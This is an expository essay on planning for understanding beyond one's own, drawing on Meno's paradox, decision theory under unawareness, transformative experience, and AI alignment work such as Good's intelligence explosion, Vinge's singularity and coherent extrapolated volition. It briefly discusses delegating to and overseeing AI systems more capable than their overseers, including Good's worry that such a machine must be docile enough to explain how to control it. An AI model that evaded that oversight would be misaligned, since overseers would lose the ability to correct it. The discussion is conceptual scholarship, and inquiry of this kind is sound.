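# Whether a limited mind can plan for understanding beyond its own

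## What it means to plan for something one cannot understand

Planning beyond one's own understanding means trying to bring about an outcome that one cannot yet represent to oneself. A student who takes up philosophy in the hope of becoming wiser is trying to do this, because if she could already think the wiser person's thoughts, she would not need the course. A company is trying to do it when it asks an AI system for a discovery that none of its own scientists could make. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether anyone can do this deliberately or whether those who seem to succeed are merely lucky. Decision theorists and, since the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers have also studied the question, using their own methods.

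The *planner* is the agent with limited understanding who chooses now. The *delegate* is the more capable agent to whom the planner hands a decision or task. The delegate may be another person, a machine, or the planner's later self.

### Three gaps

The claim that nobody can plan for what they do not understand can mean three things, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The planner may be unable to *conceive* the outcome, which is different from doubting it. A physician in the year 1000 did not doubt that antibiotics would work, because he had never thought of them. The planner may also be unable to *predict* the steps that lead to the outcome, or to *recognise* the outcome even when someone presents it and asks whether it is the one intended.

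Chess shows that a person can conceive of and recognise something without being able to predict it. An ordinary player facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, knew every legal move and could recognise checkmate, but could not reliably predict the machine's next move. Anyone who could always predict it could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, a point that writers on AI call Vinge's principle.

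Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example in which all three gaps occur together. An eleventh-century household wants to cool a room. If a neighbour suggests running river water over the floor and walls, the household understands at once, because everyone knows that river water is cold. A stranger then shows them a drawing of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a fluid until it is hot, lets it shed the heat outdoors, then lets it expand and evaporate indoors, where it turns cold and absorbs heat from the air. The household does not know that compression heats a gas or that evaporation at low pressure takes up heat, so they cannot tell from the drawing how the machine would cool the room.

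The household could not have conceived this way of cooling a room. If it hires the stranger, it cannot predict what he will do on any given morning or understand why he wants copper. It cannot recognise the drawing as a good answer. But if he builds the machine and switches it on, the household can walk in and feel that the room is cool.

So recognition can mean judging the proposal or judging the result, and the household can judge only the result. Arbital's version of the example depends on this distinction, since it stipulates that nobody runs the machine or explains it. Much of what a limited planner can hope for depends on whether anyone can judge the outcome it wants, as with a cool room, or only an expert can, as with an engineering drawing.

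Feeling the air is also a narrow test, because a machine that cooled the room while leaking an odorless, poisonous gas would pass it. The household would learn of the mistake later, perhaps too late to do anything about it. A test that can only be done after the project is carried out is little help to a planner who has only one attempt.

The gap in conception is also hard to pin down because it depends on how one describes the outcome. The household knows what it is getting if the outcome is described as "a cool room", but not if it is described as "a room cooled by the evaporation of a compressed fluid". The planner's best reply to the old charge that it cannot aim at what it does not understand starts from this fact.

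### Meno's paradox

In Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BC, Socrates and a young visitor named Meno try to say what virtue is. After Meno's definitions all fail, Socrates proposes that they keep looking together, and Meno objects (80d). *Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey 2014) separates the objection into three questions. How will Socrates search for something when he does not know at all what it is? Which of the things he does not know will he propose as the answer? And if he does find it, how will he know that this is the thing he did not know?

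Socrates reduces this to a dilemma (80e). Nobody searches for what he knows, since he already has it, or for what he does not know, since he does not know what to search for. This shorter version leaves out the question about recognition, the hardest of Meno's three. Neither version addresses the gap in prediction, because Meno and Socrates have no stronger mind working for them whose actions they might fail to foresee.

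The usual reply is that the dilemma relies on two different senses of "know". One can know enough about a thing to pick it out without knowing what it is. A reader can use the phrase "the tallest person in Peru" to pick out exactly one person without knowing their name, face or height. Philosophers call this reference by description, and it lets a planner aim at something before understanding any of its content.

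Plato himself supplies a demonstration. In the translation that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and so an area of four square feet, and asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates adds three more squares to the first to make a large square, and draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts its small square into halves of two square feet. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

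That side is √8 feet long, about 2.83, and no fraction of whole numbers equals it exactly. The boy, who counts in whole feet, cannot give its length, and Socrates tells him that he may point to the line if he would rather not count. Yet the description "the side of the eight-foot square" had picked out the right line from the beginning, and it let the boy reject two wrong answers along the way. Socrates draws the diagonal himself, though he claims that he only asks questions and teaches nothing, and the boy then checks an answer he had failed to find.

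Socrates explains that the soul learned everything in earlier lives and now recollects it, though the geometry example works without the earlier lives. He also rejects Meno's argument on practical grounds, because believing it would make us lazy.

The philosophers Gail Fine and Terence Irwin read Meno as worrying about a searcher whose mind is blank on the subject, and on that reading the searcher lacks only a description. Ebrey thinks this makes the problem too easy for Socrates, since neither he nor Meno has a blank mind about virtue. Socrates has asked for a definition that explains why every virtue is a virtue, but he has also ruled that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any part of it, before having the definition. This leaves the searcher with no clues and no standard for judging what he finds. Someone who has lost his keys knows what keys are and will recognise them, and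 someone looking for a geometric proof knows what a proof looks like. But a person who knows only that he wants "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" might pick it up without recognising it.

Ebrey's point seems right, and it limits the reply from description. A description can specify a target without giving anyone a way to tell when they have reached it. The boy can check whether a square is the eight-foot one by working out its area. "What I would want if I were wiser" may pick something out, but the planner has no such test to apply today.

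*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute into the twentieth century. The philosopher Michael Polanyi took the paradox to show that a discoverer must have some foreknowledge of the answer that he cannot put into words. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied in 1976 that a problem is well posed as soon as one has a way to generate candidate solutions and a test for them. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A person can test the even numbers one by one, and knows exactly what would refute the conjecture, without knowing whether it is true.

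Engineers have since put Simon's reply into practice. In AlphaProof Nexus, language models write and revise mathematical proofs, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects them. The most capable version proved 9 of 353 open problems in a collection that goes back to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Chuma and colleagues conclude that Simon was right that a test and a generator are enough to produce answers nobody had. They think Polanyi was still partly right, because the sense of where to look now comes from a trained network that provides no reasons, and a proof can pass the check without any human understanding it. Such a proof should satisfy a planner who wanted only a true theorem, but not one who wanted to understand it.

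*Flood and Harvest* (2026) treats the paradox as a problem in the theory of learning in the limit, which goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in 1967. In this theory, a learner sees one example after another and keeps revising its guess at the rule behind them. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, even if the learner cannot tell that this has happened. Socrates' dilemma then fails, because a search can end at the right answer without the searcher recognising it. This guarantee depends on some prior knowledge of what one is looking for; in Gold's setting, the learner starts with a restricted family of possible rules. Anyone with a deadline must also act on the current guess without knowing whether it is final.

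### How the question reached artificial intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the problem its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so people would need to build only the first ultraintelligent machine. It could design a better one, which could design a better one again, in what Good called an intelligence explosion.

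Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition, almost in passing, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This is a strange thing to rely on, because anyone with reason to doubt that the machine is docile has the same reason to doubt its instructions.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) uses the word "singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives and our old models of the world stop applying. Vinge reported that writers who tried to imagine the far future had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a mind that is only faster from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's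 mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought competition would defeat attempts to prevent the singularity. But he also thought people could still set its initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

Those two claims are in tension. If nobody can know anything about what lies beyond our understanding, it is hard to say what would make one attempt to reach it better than another. Anyone with grounds for preferring one attempt must therefore know at least a little about what lies beyond.

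### The basic concepts

An *agent* is anything that chooses among actions in view of what they are likely to lead to, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A *plan* is a course of action chosen in this way, including what to do if things turn out differently. The standard theory of how an agent should choose is *expected utility*. The agent lists the possible outcomes *o*, gives each a number *U(o)* for how much it wants that outcome, and estimates the probability of each outcome given each action *a*. It then takes the action with the highest value of

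$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o).$$

Suppose the household thinks the stranger has a 70 per cent chance of producing a cool room, which it values at 10, and that otherwise he will waste its money, which it values at −2. Hiring him is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4. River water is certain to cool the room a little, which the household values at 5, so it hires the stranger. The sum does not refer to compressors or copper, so a planner who cannot predict a single step can still calculate it. Overlooking a possible outcome is more serious than being unable to predict the steps. If the household has never thought of poisoned air, the sum omits it entirely rather than giving it a small probability.

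The 70 per cent has to come from somewhere, and the natural place is the stranger's record. Chess players have an exact version of this. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a system that rates players on their past results. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *D* points (the *Elo gap*), the weaker player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}.$$

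For a gap of 400 points this is 1/11, or about 0.09. A spectator who knows both ratings can predict the winner with some confidence without knowing how that player will win. But this confidence depends on past games, and ratings are comparable only within the group of players whose games produced them. A new kind of delegate, or an old one given a new kind of task, has no such rating.

The remaining terms come mostly from work on AI. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines a *superintelligence* as something that performs better than any human on every cognitive problem. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what the people who build and use it actually want. *Delegation* is handing a decision or task to another agent, the delegate, and *oversight* is judging and correcting what the delegate does. The *overseer* may be the planner or someone else, and is usually less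 capable than the delegate. A planner needs alignment and oversight as well as a capable delegate because ability doesn't guarantee shared goals, just as a chess rating predicts success at winning games but not whether the stronger player is on one's side.

A planner who wanted to reach an outcome beyond its own understanding would have to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Choose an action now, although some of the possible outcomes are ones it has no concept of.
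2. Fix a goal whose content it does not yet grasp.
3. Work out what it can foresee about a mind stronger than its own, and whether planning against such a mind is futile.
4. Decide when to let a better-informed agent choose.
5. Find grounds for trusting a successor more capable than the agent that built it.
6. Check answers that it could not have found.
7. Judge between stronger advisers who disagree.
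8. Supervise stronger systems in stages, with each stage helping to oversee the next.
9. Raise its own understanding first, as far as that will go (some philosophers hold that certain concepts are permanently closed to human minds).

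## Choosing when some outcomes cannot be conceived

Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose 1954 book gave decision theory its standard form, set out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a *state* (a complete description of how the world might turn out, as far as the choice is concerned), and each cell holds what the act would lead to in that state. The planner assigns probabilities to the states. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that these probabilities can express ignorance about which state is the true one, but not ignorance that a state exists. Many later theorists let the planner use a range of probabilities, such as 45 to 55 per cent for heads on an untested coin, but still assumed a complete list of states.

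*How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) recounts an objection that the economist G. L. S. Shackle raised in the 1950s to theories that divide all the probability among a known list of hypotheses. If five hypotheses share all the probability and a sixth turns up, the planner has to take some probability away from the first five. A planner who suspects a sixth exists therefore has reason to think her present numbers are too high, but such a theory gives her no way to lower them.

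### Why the standard model has no room for unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that one cannot model unawareness by keeping Savage's columns and adding a record of what the planner is aware of in each.

One example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. Hart did not know that the city would forbid it, and he did not know that he did not know, because the possibility had not occurred to him. People who have never had a child, by contrast, can wonder what it would be like because they have heard of it, even though they do not understand it.

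In the model, an *event* *E* is a set of states. *K(E)* is the set of states in which the planner knows that *E* has happened, and *U(E)* is the set in which she is unaware of *E*. Ω is the set of all states, ∅ is the empty set, and ¬ means "every state outside". Dekel and colleagues assume:

- *Plausibility*: *U(E)* ⊆ ¬*K(E)* ∩ ¬*K*¬*K(E)*. If she is unaware of *E*, she does not know *E* and does not know that she does not know it.
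- *KU introspection*: *KU(E)* = ∅. She never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*: *U(E)* ⊆ *UU(E)*. If she is unaware of *E*, she is unaware of being unaware of it.
- *Necessitation*: *K*(Ω) = Ω. She always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either it rains or it doesn't".

The proof takes one line:

$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))=\neg K(\neg\varnothing)=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing.$$

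If Hart is unaware of the driveway rule, he is also unaware that he is unaware of it. By plausibility, he then does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the rule. But by KU introspection he never knows that he is unaware of it, so "Hart does not know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state. By necessitation, he knows anything that is true in every state, including this statement, which contradicts the result from plausibility. Hart must therefore have been aware of the rule from the start, and the same argument applies to every event.

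Giving up necessitation does not help much. Suppose we require only that someone who is aware of a thing knows the trivial truths about it, for example that if the city forbids the driveway, then the city forbids the driveway. Dekel and colleagues show that, under this weaker requirement, a planner who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The trouble comes from treating a thought as only a set of states. "The room is cool" is true in exactly the same states as "the room is cool, and either a compressor cooled it or no compressor did". The eleventh-century household can think the first but not the second, yet the model represents both as the same event. Dekel and colleagues also blame the use of the same states for both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the planner's, since the planner's descriptions should leave out any concept she lacks.

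Two papers dispute the result. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that real unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the standard model, and he proposes a revised version of that model. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object to a different part of the proof. The proof assumes that the axioms hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what the planner considers possible, but the arguments for the axioms support them only in states that describe real situations. Fritz and Lederman build a three-state model in which the planner knows every tautology and all the axioms hold in the one real state, yet she is unaware of something in that state.

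I don't think this solves the problem, though, because Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result. Suppose that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p and of q, and that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p. Then, in a standard model, anyone aware of one thing is aware of everything. Fritz and Lederman reply that some kinds of awareness do not obey the rule about "and". They distinguish attending to something from having the concepts to think of it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory had the concepts to think about a dog that did nothing in the night, but he paid it no attention. The planner lacks the concepts, and the rule seems to hold for that kind of unawareness, because it is hard to see how someone could conceive of "p and q" without being able to conceive of p.

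One repair, by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, replaces the single set of states with many, ordered from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. A planner reasons within a poor set, where each state stands for a group of states in a richer one. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) describes how unawareness would then show in a person's choices. A buyer who is certain that a machine will not leak ignores what the contract pays if it leaks, but cares what it pays if it doesn't. A buyer who has never thought of leaks ignores both payments.

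### When a new possibility appears

Even with a model that allows unawareness, the planner needs to know what to do with her probabilities when she thinks of something new. Bayes's rule covers only the opposite case. Evidence strikes out some possibilities, and the planner scales up the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper published in its final form in 2013, run this backwards. When a new possibility appears, the planner takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so that their relative odds stay the same:

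$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(E)}{P_{\text{new}}(F)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(E)}{P_{\text{old}}(F)}.$$

Suppose a captain sailing west gives himself a 50 per cent chance of reaching India, 30 per cent of turning back and 20 per cent of shipwreck. Then he hears that there may be an unknown continent in the way. If he gives that a 40 per cent chance, the others fall to 30, 18 and 12 per cent, still in the ratio 5:3:2. The rule of keeping this ratio fixed determines how he divides the remaining 60 per cent, but he must choose the 40 per cent some other way.

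Karni and Vierø also cover new links between things the planner already knows. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about bowls, mosquitoes and yellow fever, but gave no probability to the bowls spreading the disease. Bayes's rule can never raise a probability from zero, but Karni and Vierø let the planner shift probability to such a link once she discovers it.

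The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) deny that the relative odds of the old possibilities should always stay the same when someone thinks of a new one. In one of their examples, someone wonders whether the film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. She then realizes that the dialogue may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner would pick something easy, and she associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy. In another example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house and suspects an affair. When someone suggests that the two may be planning his birthday party, an affair seems less likely to him relative to their just being good friends.

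A defender of the rule can reply that these people did more than add a possibility, because the new idea also changed what their existing evidence supported. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) separates these two steps. A patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then applies Bayes's rule, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. The odds of A against B are still two to one, because the doctor's news was only about C.

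But Piermont also shows that this guarantees little. If the new evidence cuts across all the old possibilities, neither including nor excluding any of them completely, the old odds may change in any way, as long as those that were zero stay at zero. The film example fits this description, since easy dialogue can occur in any of the films she was considering. So reverse Bayesianism works when a discovery adds an item to the list, but fails when it changes how the planner sees the items already there. Someone hoping to become wiser should expect discoveries of the second kind, and can't count on keeping her present odds after them.

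### A place for what nobody has thought of

In these models the planner never expects to be surprised, however often she has been surprised before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, published in 2017) gives her that expectation by adding a *catch-all outcome*, *x*, defined as "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, for many, or for none.

In their example, each of two drugs may succeed, fail, or have some effect nobody has imagined, called *x*, which gives nine possible states. The planner can fully describe four of them, and the other five include *x*. She can't give probabilities to particular unimagined effects, but she can give a probability to discovering one and say how much she would like or dislike that.

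Karni and Vierø want these attitudes to show up in choices, so they allow only bets that someone could eventually settle. A promise to deliver "whatever new outcome we discover" makes sense in the five states where a discovery occurs but not in the four where none does. With this restriction, they derive a version of expected utility with one extra number, the utility of the unknown. A high value represents excitement about what may turn up, and a low value represents fear of it. A discovery can lower or raise the probability of further surprises. Each new region on the map left less of the Earth to explore, but the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA suggested that there was more to learn than people had supposed.

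Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build a similar idea into a rule for choosing acts. Their planner has beliefs about what causes what, and revises them when she sees something that those beliefs cannot explain. For each act *a* she estimates the chance ξ(*a*) of such a surprise. She also guesses a single number, *v\**, for what it would be worth to learn something unforeseeable. Leaving out the details of how she updates, the value of an act is

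$$V^*(a)=\xi(a)\,v^*+(1-\xi(a))\,EV(a),$$

where *EV(a)* is its ordinary expected value, including the later choices it makes possible.

Suppose act A has a 5 per cent chance of surprise and an expected value of 10 if no surprise occurs, while act B has a 30 per cent chance and an expected value of 8. If *v\** is the average value of a surprise, A is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05*v\** = 9.5 + 0.05*v\**, and B is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3*v\** = 5.6 + 0.3*v\**. B is better once *v\** exceeds 3.9/0.25 = 15.6. B's greater chance of surprise could not make up for its lower expected value unless surprises were worth more than 10 on average. If they were worth exactly 10, A would be worth 10 and B would be worth 8.6. A planner should therefore give up expected value for a greater chance of surprise only if she thinks surprises are better, on average, than the best act she can foresee.

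The threshold also depends heavily on the estimated chances. If B's chance of surprise is 10 per cent instead of 30, *v\** has to exceed 46.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate bad surprises with a story about a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, many escaped, and the city ended up with more snakes than before. In the paper's example, the governor expects −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but actually gets −5. Suppose he had looked only one period ahead and had thought that the bounty carried a 30 per cent chance of a surprise and that doing nothing carried none. He would have refused to pay the bounty only if he had set *v\**, the value of a surprise, below about −4.3, so merely admitting that something unforeseen might happen would not have been enough to stop him.

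### Keeping options open

A planner who can't say what will surprise her can still prepare by leaving herself something to do about it. The economist David Kreps gave the standard account of this in 1979. He considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who would rather have a menu of steak and fish than a menu with only one of them is behaving as if she does not yet know what she will want. Kreps proved that if a larger menu is never worse, and a further consistency condition holds, one can represent her ranking of menus as

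$$V(M)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in M}u(x,s).$$

She did not have to list the states *s* in this formula beforehand; Kreps infers them from her choices. Dekel and colleagues say they represent unforeseen contingencies in her mind.

To see what flexibility is worth, suppose a project pays 10 if things go as expected, but there is a 30 per cent chance that something unforeseen makes it worthless. Committing to it has an expected value of 7. For a cost of 1, the planner can keep open a second project that would pay 8 if the first became worthless. This raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 8.4, and she can calculate it without specifying what might go wrong.

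Ordinary uncertainty also makes flexibility valuable, so preferring a larger menu of options does not prove that someone is unaware of some possible outcomes. Offering her a complete contract, which specifies an action for every contingency, helps distinguish the two cases. A planner who can list every contingency loses nothing by signing, but one who suspects that the list is incomplete has reason to pay for the right to decide later. Proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would postpone irreversible decisions until it understood more, apply the same reasoning to a whole civilisation.

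But the second project helps only if the planner notices in time to switch that the first has failed, and if the surprise doesn't also ruin the second. Both conditions are assumptions about a surprise she can't conceive. Waiting is also an act with unforeseen consequences.

### Where could *v\** come from?

Halpern and colleagues call *v\** the planner's best guess but do not explain how she should form it. Their model lets her revise the chance of surprise as she observes more, but gives her no way to revise *v\**. A natural approach is to use past surprises. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, endorses Simon Grant and John Quiggin's argument that people who have often discovered things they had never thought of should expect more such discoveries.

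Schipper makes this exact with a formula that statisticians developed for predicting the discovery of new species. After *T* observations, of which *N* were novelties, the probability that the next one will be a novelty is

$$\frac{\alpha N+\theta}{T+\theta}.$$

Here θ reflects how strongly the planner expected novelty at the outset, and α how much each novelty leads her to expect another. Suppose that 6 of a laboratory's first 20 projects produced something nobody had imagined. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the next project has a 4/21 chance of doing so, or 19 per cent. With α = 0, which gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the chance is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The estimate from the same record therefore depends heavily on the choice of α. The formula is also only reasonable if each project is drawn in much the same way as the last.

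This gives the planner ξ, but she still needs *v\**. She could average the values of past surprises, but the average may depend on a single case. If nineteen surprises were worth 17 each, she would set *v\** at 17 and choose act B. If a twentieth were worth −200, the average would fall to 6.15 and she should choose A. Records also leave out any surprise that destroyed the people who would have written it down. This omission matters for one use Schipper has in mind, predicting novel events that could devastate civilisation.

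Using one *v\** for every act is also a problem. Opening an old letter and releasing a new virus may both lead to something unforeseeable, but few people would value both surprises equally. If each act gets its own *v\**, however, the planner has to guess a number for every act and can justify almost any choice by adjusting the guesses.

Perhaps, then, she should use a range of values instead of a single number. Karni and Vierø report a result by the economist Asen Kochov, in which someone who knows that her view of the world is incomplete has a set of probability distributions instead of one. Similarly, suppose the planner can say only that *v\** lies between 5 and 25. At 5, act A is worth 9.75 and B is worth 7.1. At 25, A is worth 10.75 and B is worth 13.1. If she ranks one act above another only when every value in the range agrees, she ranks neither above the other. They are not equally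 good either, because a slightly improved A would still not rank above B. She could avoid this by always assuming the worst value, in which case she would choose A, but nothing in her evidence requires her to be that cautious.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in essays from 2025 on unawareness and altruism, argues that this is the usual situation for anyone who wants to do the most good impartially. Such a person cares how her acts affect everyone, including people in the distant future. She has never thought of most of those effects, or has only the vaguest idea of them, so any precise value she gave them would be arbitrary. If she instead uses ranges that reflect her uncertainty, they overlap for nearly every pair of acts, and she has no impartial altruistic reason to prefer one to the other.

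When we compare two acts, their unforeseen effects cancel out in the formula of Halpern and colleagues if both acts have the same chance of surprise, because *v\** then adds the same amount to each. DiGiovanni does not accept that ignorance entitles us to assume that the effects cancel. We may have no reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects are better than the other's, and still have no reason to think that they are equally good.

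He seems right about the impartial altruist. She has no record from which to estimate *v\**, because nobody has observed an act's total effect on the future. A laboratory that wants useful compounds can rank its projects because it ignores most of their consequences. It runs many similar projects, learns within a few years what came of each, and can count its surprises and assess what they were worth to it.

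## Aiming at a goal whose content one does not yet grasp

A laboratory can estimate the value of its past surprises because its goal of finding useful compounds stays the same after each one. But becoming wiser will change what a person wants as well as what she knows, so she may end up judging the change by a standard she does not hold today.

### A person whose values will change

The philosopher L. A. Paul made such choices a separate topic of study in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) summarises the argument with an imaginary case. Dracula offers a woman one chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives and urge her to join them, but they say that only a vampire can understand what is good about being one.

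Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way. Seeing the sky would do this for someone who had never seen colour. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences or her sense of who she is. A transformative experience is both. Paul's real-life examples include emigrating, joining the military and having a first child.

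Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and what matters to her is what her life as a parent would be like. The expected utility formula requires a number *U(o)* for that life, which she can't supply without living it. Having the child may also change how she ranks lives, giving her one function *U* before the birth and another after it, and the formula doesn't determine which she should use. In an interview with The Good Men Project, Paul contrasts this with buying ice cream, where the buyer can see all the flavours and knows which she prefers.

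The woman could ask other parents, or look up how satisfied parents like her tend to be. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that one can average over uncertainty about one's own future utilities like any other uncertainty. Paul answers that such evidence shows what parenthood was like for other people, and that even an accurate forecast of how much joy and stress the woman would feel would leave out what the life would be like. This seems true, but it matters only to someone who wants to choose on that basis. A person can sensibly choose on other grounds, such as picking a restaurant by its ratings without being able to imagine the food.

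The vampires raise a harder problem. We can trust their reports only if becoming a vampire left their judgement intact, and Paul suggests that Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires. If the bite would make anyone approve of having been bitten, their approval is no evidence that being a vampire is good.

In her book, Paul suggests basing the choice instead on whether one wants to discover what the new life and the new self would be like. This resembles putting a single value *v\** on a surprise and has the same weakness, since the discovery may be bad.

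Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), denies that people usually make such changes all at once. In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student cannot yet hear what is good about a symphony, so she cannot have a music lover's reason for listening. Callard says she acts instead on a *proleptic* reason, a provisional one that stands in for the better reason she hopes to acquire. She may keep herself awake through a concert by promising herself chocolate, though she knows that chocolate is a poor reason to listen to music. If the class works, she will later be able to say what she was aiming for.

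The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives love as another example of gradual transformation. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee together doesn't transform anyone, but a long series of such steps can.

Unlike Dracula's guest, the student changes gradually, so after each month she can compare what she now hears with what she hoped for, and she can stop. She also learns to recognise the goal while approaching it, which answers part of Meno's question. But gradual change doesn't guarantee a good result. A recruit to a cult may also begin with a dim sense that the members have something valuable, take one easy step after another, and end up valuing whatever the cult values. Callard explains how someone can rationally aim at a value she does not yet have, but the account is less useful for helping that person tell whether she is learning to see a value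 or merely getting used to something worthless.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group that must decide together. Leaving out the past selves, the value of a life *o* is

$$U(o)=w\,U_{\text{now}}(o)+(1-w)\,U_{\text{later}}(o),$$

where *w* is the weight of the present self and *U*<sub>later</sub> belongs to the self who would be living that life. Suppose the woman's present self gives 8 to staying childless and 4 to parenthood. If she had a child, her later self would give parenthood 9, and if she did not, her later self would give childlessness 7. Parenthood then scores 9 − 5*w* and childlessness 7 + *w*, so she should have the child if *w* is less than one third.

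The arithmetic does not determine the weight *w*, and it assumes that a 9 from one self means as much as a 9 from another. A later self who gave 10 to any life could outweigh the present one, and the best plan would then be to become as easily pleased as possible. To avoid this, *w* has to depend on whether the later self has learned something or has only changed, which the planner must judge without yet being able to follow that self's reasons.

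### Telling a delegate how to find the goal

Callard's student finds out what she wants as she goes along, but a planner who hands a goal to a powerful delegate may have to give the instructions before any such learning takes place. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses several ways to give an AI system its motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, explains that one way is to write the right motives in directly, like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. A planner who does not know what she ultimately wants can't do that, but she can still use *indirect specification*, which fixes the goal by describing how to find it.

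Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

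To extrapolate the volition of humanity, the AI starts with a model of every living person's mind, in as much detail as it needs to predict how that person's views would change. It then alters the models in four ways:

- People *know more*. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They *think faster*, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone who meant to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds a simpler way after another week's thought.
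- They become *more the people they wished they were*. Fred wants to kill Steve and claims it is to protect others, but in fact he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier wish, so the AI leaves it out.
- They *grow up farther together*. The AI models people arguing with and influencing one another instead of thinking alone.

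Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation of someone's wishes less reliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might develop in several directions. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is small for box B, which Fred would accept at once, but if it were great enough, he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

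The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity may outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same essay he moved this rule out of the starting procedure, because requiring so much agreement could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

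Yudkowsky calls the procedure an *initial dynamic*. Its purpose is to find out what code people would want the AI to run. The result need not be a list of values, and people might want the AI to replace the procedure with something else. That is why he does not have the AI grant each person's extrapolated wishes separately. People who start with a joint procedure can later choose an individual one, but if they start with an individual one, nobody can revise the rules for how the separate wishes fit together.

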